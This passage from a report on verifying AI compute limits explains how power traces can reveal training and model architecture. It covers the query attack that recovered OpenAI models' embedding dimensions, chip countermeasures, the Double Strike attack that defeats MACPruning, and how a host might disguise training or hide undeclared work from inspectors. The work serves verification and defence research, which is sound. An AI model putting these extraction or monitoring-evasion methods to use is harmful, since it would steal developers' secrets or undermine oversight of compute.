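| 1 | GPU's own sensors | 98.2% accuracy (Rahman and Tajdari) | Not tested |
| 1 | Simulated site meter | 33% of runs (Kimpson and colleagues) | Not tested |

No row shows both results for the same recordings, so we can't tell from the table whether there is a sampling rate at which detection works and recovery fails. The timings suggest there could be one. In the earlier example, a training step lasted four seconds and a layer pass about 20 milliseconds, so a meter that averaged over half a second would keep the step and lose most of the layer pattern. But its readings would still show average power, and might still reveal the total memory in use.

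Researchers could test this by recording a set of models during both training and inference at a high sampling rate, then downsampling the recordings to progressively lower rates. At each rate, one team would try to detect training and another would try to recover the architecture. The models should differ in one setting at a time, such as the number of layers, so that the second team couldn't succeed just by recognising overall size. Some architectures should be left out of the attack's training data to show whether it can do more than choose from a list of known ones. Running both tests with and without average power would show how much each depends on it.

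Gargiulo and Kulp have done half of this experiment. They downsampled their recordings to nine rates and measured how accurately they could detect training at each one. Accuracy stayed between 92 and 97%, even at 38,000 readings per second. They have published the recordings, so someone could now try to identify which of the 17 models produced each one. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. A harder test would be to estimate the number of layers in a model left out of the training data.

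Their slowest sampling rate is close to the one Maia and colleagues used to recover layers, and their recordings can't cover the rates of ordinary power meters because the probe has a 34 Hz cut-off. Wang and colleagues' dataset, with ten readings per second, could cover part of that range. Neither dataset includes several machines behind one meter, so testing that case, which matters most for a rack or building, would need new recordings.

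## How can a site limit what its power traces give away?

No one has yet found a sampling rate at which power traces reveal training but not the architecture, so a host that accepts power monitoring needs other protections. Some slow the chips, and some make it harder for the inspector to detect training. Whether they are worthwhile depends on what the host would lose if an observer worked out the architecture.

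### What a leaked design is worth

Developers who release a model's weights also publish its layer counts and dimensions, because nobody could run the model without them. Meta's early LLaMA models, for instance, have embedding dimensions of 4,096 to 8,192. Developers who only sell access to a model usually keep these figures secret. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) note in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and architecture, citing competition and safety. Google withheld the same details for PaLM 2.

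Carlini and colleagues then recovered the embedding dimension of several OpenAI models by sending them queries. A language model's last layer turns a list of h numbers, where h is the embedding dimension, into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W · (list of h numbers)

W is a matrix with one row per token and h columns. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens, each query would produce five scores, and every set of scores would be a mixture of the same two columns. An observer with two independent sets could combine them to build any other. With a real model, the attacker collects sets of scores until new ones can be built from those already collected. The number of independent sets is h.

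OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers raised the scores of four tokens at a time, so that each group appeared beside the same reference token, and reconstructed the full set of scores from the results. This cost about $1 for a model called ada, whose dimension was 1,024, and $2 for babbage, whose dimension was 2,048. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo it cost about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed those results but asked the researchers not to publish them. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

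Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this last layer, although a model's width often indicates its total size. Someone who knows only the architecture still has to train the model, and Mohammadi and colleagues cite estimates of over $100 million for training models such as GPT-4.

Knowledge of how to train well may be worth more. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A rival with the same chips could therefore gain a lot from a leading developer's methods.

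Layer counts are only a small part of a lab's methods for building models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. The three models had nearly identical pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Kaplan uses these figures to show how much reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for doing tasks well, can add. Counting the layers in all three models would not have revealed the reason for the improvement.

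A power trace sampled slowly might reveal more about reinforcement learning than about the network's layers. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating answers and updating weights, so the trace could show how long a developer spends on each. It might also show when pretraining ended. No one appears to have tested this, but the training schedule could be more useful to a rival than the layer count, and coarse averaging would hide the schedule less well than the layer count.

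Developers guard this kind of information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR, an outside evaluator, see internal evidence and then redacted most of what METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Developers often keep total training compute secret too, although many agreements would limit it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that publishing the company's figures put it at a competitive disadvantage but thought the issue was important enough to justify it. Shields and filters cannot resolve the conflict between secrecy and verification, because an inspector who checks a compute limit has to learn something about compute.

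Current attacks are also best at recovering what rivals already know, and they can't identify a type of layer that its inventor has kept secret. The host still has some reason to worry, because an expert might notice an unfamiliar pattern, and an inspector who keeps a trace can analyse it again when better methods appear.

### Protections on the chip

Engineers who protect cipher chips use two general approaches, masking and hiding. Masking makes the numbers inside the chip random, while hiding makes the measurements harder to interpret.

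A masked chip splits each secret number into random parts and works on them separately. To multiply a weight of 13 by an input of 3, it might draw the random number 200 and store the weight as 200 and 69. These add up to 269, which is 13 if the chip's numbers wrap around at 256. Multiplying each part by 3 gives 88 and 207 after wrapping, and these add up to 295, which wraps to 39. The chip draws a new random number each time, so the power it uses on either part doesn't depend on the weight. Activation functions are harder to mask, because ReLU depends on the sign of the total and the chip has to find that sign without adding the parts together.

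*A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2023) reviews the overheads of masking. One fully masked design was only 3.5% slower but took up 5.9 times the chip area. Another added 64% to the area and had an energy overhead of 5.5 times. A data centre could not add such circuits to GPUs it already owns. Masking would also leave the architecture exposed, since the chip would still run the same layers in the same order. And if a host could switch masking on and off, it could hide undeclared work behind the difference in energy use.

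Shuffling is a form of hiding in which the chip multiplies a neuron's inputs by their weights in a random order. With 20 inputs, an attacker looking at one moment in the trace has a one in 20 chance of seeing the weight they want. The correlation falls to about a twentieth, and because the number of recordings needed rises with the inverse square of the correlation, the attacker needs about 400 times as many. Adding up all 20 moments can reduce that to about 20 times as many. Shuffling doesn't change which activation function the chip runs or how long it takes.

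Breier and colleagues addressed activation functions by adding random delays on a microcontroller:

| Activation function | Average time without delays | Average time with delays |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.02 milliseconds | 6.31 milliseconds |
| Sigmoid | 0.45 milliseconds | 6.72 milliseconds |
| Tanh | 0.52 milliseconds | 6.81 milliseconds |

Individual times with delays ranged from about 3 to 10 milliseconds, so one measurement gives little information about which function ran. But the functions' average times still differ by almost as much as they did without the delays. An attacker who could time ReLU and sigmoid separately a few thousand times should be able to tell them apart. The researchers' statistical test checked whether the timing depended on the network's input, not whether it differed between functions.

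The delays would make a neuron with 4,096 inputs 2.8 to 11% slower, because it spends most of its time on multiplication. By the same timings, a neuron with 20 inputs would take about 14 times as long as it would without the delays.

At a data centre, delays between GPUs may be more useful than delays inside them. In the earlier example, each layer pass lasted 20 milliseconds and each training step four seconds. If a host staggered groups of GPUs, each holding a full copy of the model, evenly across 20 milliseconds, their layer ripples would largely cancel in the building's total power draw. Each step would take at most 0.5% longer, and the inspector would still see the four-second rhythm almost unchanged. No one appears to have tried this, and it would not hide the ripples from a meter on a rack that held only one group.

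### How Double Strike undid random skipping

Some designers have tried to reduce the overhead of protection by having the network do slightly less work. MACPruning, a 2025 method, randomly skips multiplications that matter little to accuracy. Its designers expected this to make the number of traces an attacker needs grow exponentially, because the attacker would not know which weights had contributed to the running total, and the same weight would appear at different times in different traces.

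In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) showed that the trace reveals which multiplications the chip skipped. The program checks whether each input pixel is important and, if it isn't, uses a random bit to decide whether to skip it. Each pixel's stretch of trace differs in length and shape depending on whether the pixel was important, skipped, or unimportant but processed anyway.

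The attacker slides examples of these patterns along the trace and labels each stretch. The attacker then sets the skipped pixels to zero in the record of the inputs, extracts the stretches for important pixels and joins them together. The traces line up again, so ordinary correlation power analysis works.

The team tested this on a small network running on a 7.37 MHz microcontroller, using 50,000 traces. They had to write their own version of MACPruning because its designers had not released the code:

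| Set-up | Important weights recovered |
|---|---|
| MACPruning on, ordinary attack | 3 of 25 |
| MACPruning on, Double Strike attack | 24 of 25 |

The one weight that Double Strike missed also resisted the attack in some tests with MACPruning off. The attack also recovered all ten unimportant weights the researchers targeted, because this chip leaked some information about each weight while processing the next one. The researchers gave the attacker the correct earlier weights at every step, so a full attack would be somewhat harder.

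Casalino and colleagues argue that rewriting the program without branches would not solve the problem, because doing a multiplication and skipping it would still look different. Other low-overhead defences have similar limits. Randomness protects a network only if the observer can't see the random choices, and a host that fills gaps in its power trace with fake work must make that work indistinguishable from real work. The constant memory traffic described earlier avoids this problem because its fake requests are the same size as real ones, though it slows the system.

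### Shields, filters and batteries

Protections around the machines work with existing chips. The most detailed proposal is MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), but it assumes a dishonest host. In its scenario, inspectors monitor an AI site's data cables and build defences to stop the host from smuggling data past the monitoring by radio, sound or power line. This section concerns an honest host that wants to keep an inspector from learning too much.

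The same physics applies, but the acceptable leak is very different. MIRI's proposal tolerates a few thousand bits per second, because at 5,000 bits per second a host would need more than three years to smuggle out a 70-billion-parameter model. An architecture takes far fewer bits to describe, and a layer count alone takes fewer than ten. The proposal uses a standard formula for the most information a noisy channel can carry:

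bits per second = B × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

B is the range of frequencies available, which is at most half the sampling rate. A meter that takes one reading per second, with a signal 10,000 times as strong as the noise, could carry up to 6.6 bits per second, or about 570,000 bits a day. One-minute averages could still carry about 9,600 bits a day. Most of those bits would be unrelated to the architecture, but the formula can't guarantee that, so a low sampling rate is no substitute for averaging.

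A steel sheet one millimetre thick stops almost all radio emissions at the frequencies GPUs leak, so the weak points are the openings for air, water and cables. MIRI's design runs all three through passages with at least two right-angle bends. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Since radio power falls with the square of distance, a receiver five metres from the source would get a signal as faint as one from an unshielded source 500 kilometres away. An enclosure that has to let cooling air through would weaken signals less.

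Slow magnetic fields pass through metal much more easily. One centimetre of copper hardly affects fields below 200 Hz, including those from the 50 Hz layer ripple in the earlier example. These fields fade quickly with distance, so the host would also have to keep sensors away from the enclosure's walls.

MIRI estimates that a full set of defences for eight racks, excluding guards and inspections, would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1 to 0.5% of the price of the racks. An enclosure protects the host from eavesdropping with antennas and doesn't hinder an inspector who relies on power meters.

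MIRI's design puts the inspector's antennas inside the enclosure, pointed at the racks, to catch hidden transmitters. Those antennas could pick up the emissions that Xiao and colleagues used to recover architectures. MIRI also suggests keeping the sensors' exact sensitivity secret to deter cheating, but a host worried about its designs would want to know exactly what every sensor can detect. An agreement that guarded against both cheating and leaks would have to seal the antennas' readings inside a device that reports only an alarm.

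Power-line filters stop fast signals from travelling out along the power cables. They have to let through frequencies up to at least ten times the mains frequency, and commercial ones let through frequencies up to several thousand hertz. A filter would therefore block the very fast signals that attackers need to recover weights, but it would let the layer ripple and the training steps through unchanged.

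The battery system of Jensen and colleagues reduces a power swing that repeats every four seconds to about 6% of its original size. The equation behind that figure implies that only about 0.03% of a 50 Hz layer ripple would remain. If 10,000 GPUs produced a four-second swing of 5.6 megawatts, about 340 kilowatts would reach the grid. That might be enough to detect training at a site with one large job, but other jobs could hide it. A host would want the meter on the grid side of the battery, while an inspector would want it on the side nearer the chips. The inspector's placement is better, because a meter there can average out the layer ripple and still record the training steps.

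A site can block ordinary users from reading the GPUs' sensors, as NVIDIA advises for sensitive work. This protects the host from other customers on the same chip, but an inspector who relies on those readings would need separate access. The agreement could list which readings the inspector gets and leave out the most revealing, such as memory use.

### Limits written into the agreement

An agreement can fix how long the meter averages its readings. The table shows how much of each rhythm could survive, using the averaging formula given earlier:

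| Averaging period | 50 Hz layer ripple | Training step of one second | Training step of four seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a second | At most 1.3% | 64% | 97% |
| One second | At most 0.6% | 0% | 90% |
| Ten seconds | At most 0.06% | At most 3% | 13% |
| One minute | At most 0.01% | At most 0.5% | At most 2% |

In this example, averaging over half a second already removes nearly all of the layer ripple. Averaging over a minute would leave the inspector with only total energy and the start and stop times of long jobs, but the host would gain little from this unless it also wanted to hide its training schedule.

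The meter itself has to enforce the limit. If it samples quickly and averages in software, it briefly holds the fast readings, and someone could alter the program to store them. An electronic filter ahead of the sampling circuit removes fast changes before the meter records anything. Either side can test the filter by feeding in a 50 Hz ripple and checking that almost none of it appears in the output. Both sides would need to agree on the meter's design, and the meter would need a seal that shows tampering.

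Delaying the release of power traces protects a site only if the secrets in them lose value over time. OpenAI allowed Carlini and colleagues to publish the dimensions of ada, babbage and a later version of babbage because it had already retired those models. A host could hold back its power readings for a year. So that the host couldn't alter them unnoticed in the meantime, the inspector could collect a cryptographic fingerprint of the readings each day, a short code that would no longer match if any reading changed. The fingerprint would not reveal false values recorded by the meter.

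Delaying the release of readings protects the host's training schedule as well as details of its model's layers, but the inspector may then learn of a violation too late to stop it. The 70-billion-parameter run in the earlier example took 16 days, so an inspector who received the readings after a year could use them only to prove a violation. As a compromise, the host could release the daily energy total at once and the detailed readings later, or only if a dispute arose.

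METR's work at Anthropic shows another way to limit what leaves a site. METR saw the sensitive evidence, and Anthropic could redact it from the published report. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This works when the host trusts the reviewer. A host would find it harder to accept with inspectors from a rival state, who could remember what they had seen.

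### A box that shows only an answer

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same conflict. Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons, which an inspector can measure to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead component. But the full measurement would also reveal classified details of the weapon. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a solution in the Trilateral Initiative.

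The initiative's members designed an information barrier. Detectors and a computer inside a closed enclosure took the full measurement and compared it with agreed thresholds, and the inspector saw only green or red lights. The lights showed whether plutonium was present, whether its mix of isotopes was typical of weapons, and whether its mass was above an agreed minimum. Prototypes cut their own power if someone opened the enclosure, so no data remained to read. The initiative ended without the countries putting the system into regular use.

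Britain and Norway later developed a simpler barrier together. In 2009 they also rehearsed inspecting a warhead's dismantlement. Norway played the nuclear power, Britain played the inspector, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead.

A similar box for an AI site could contain a fast power meter and one of the training detectors described earlier. It might show one light a day, green for no training and red for possible training. The inspector would receive at most one bit a day, compared with up to 570,000 bits from a meter read once per second. The host would not have to smooth its power, since the fast readings would never leave the box. The box could also make the signature check safer by keeping the fast recordings of the host's own model inside.

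The agreement would have to fix the question in advance. If the box reported whether a run had used more than a certain amount of energy, and the inspector could change that limit, each answer would halve the range of possible values. After 20 answers, the inspector would know the total to within about a millionth of the original range.

Both sides would have to trust the box. The host would worry that it secretly stored or transmitted readings, and the inspector would worry that the host had built in a way to turn the light green. Whichever side supplied the box, the other would have reason to suspect it. One remedy is to design it together, build many identical copies and let each side pick some at random to take apart. MIRI gives the formula for this kind of sampling:

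chance of finding a flaw = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a tenth of the copies of the box were flawed, taking apart 29 would find at least one flawed copy with 95% probability. This assumes that taking a box apart always reveals the flaw, which is doubtful for a change hidden inside a chip. Older, simpler chips would make the check easier. The box could also sit inside a shielded enclosure and change its light only at a fixed time, which would leave it few ways to send out a hidden message.

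In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way for nuclear inspectors to check a warhead without recording its secret design. Before the measurement, the host loads the detectors with extra counts, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total. If a genuine warhead would add 300 counts at one spot, the host loads 700 there, for a total of 1,000. A different object gives uneven totals. The inspector chooses at random which detectors to use on a reference warhead and which on the item under inspection, so the host can't safely load false counts.

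This would be hard to copy for power traces because a computing job does not repeat exactly, as the false alarms in Kimpson's signature check showed.

A yes-or-no answer is also harder to use at an AI site. A host can disguise its training, which made detection much less reliable in Rahman and Tajdari's tests. An inspector who sees only a light would miss a new disguise that raw readings might reveal. A red light would also need a follow-up procedure, since the host would have to show that the alarm was false without revealing its model. The box would probably work best alongside a coarse meter, so that the inspector could compare its readings with the light.

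### Four ways to share power data

The table assumes that the rack and building meters average over half a second and that the inspector can trust the instruments.

| Option | What it may expose | What it can verify | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings from each GPU, once per second | Rough model size, memory use, training schedule, and perhaps which known model is running | Whether each GPU is training | Strong for detecting ordinary training, with 98.2% of windows correct on nine GPU models. Weaker for disguised training. No one has tested architecture recovery at this rate. |
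| Rack averages | Step length, checkpoint pauses and the average power of a group of GPUs | Whether a rack is taking part in synchronised training, and how much energy it uses | Weak. It rests on calculations and on measurements from up to 16 machines, not on tests with rack meters. |
| Building meter | Total energy, step length and the timing of large runs | Whether the site is running a large synchronised job, and an upper limit on its energy | Moderate for detection, which caught at least 96% of ordinary runs in simulation. Real sites show similar rhythms, but no one has confirmed their cause. No one has published an architecture attack. |
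| Yes-or-no box | One bit per answer, plus anything a hidden flaw lets out | Only the question agreed in advance | Prototypes exist for nuclear inspections. No one appears to have tested one on AI power data. |
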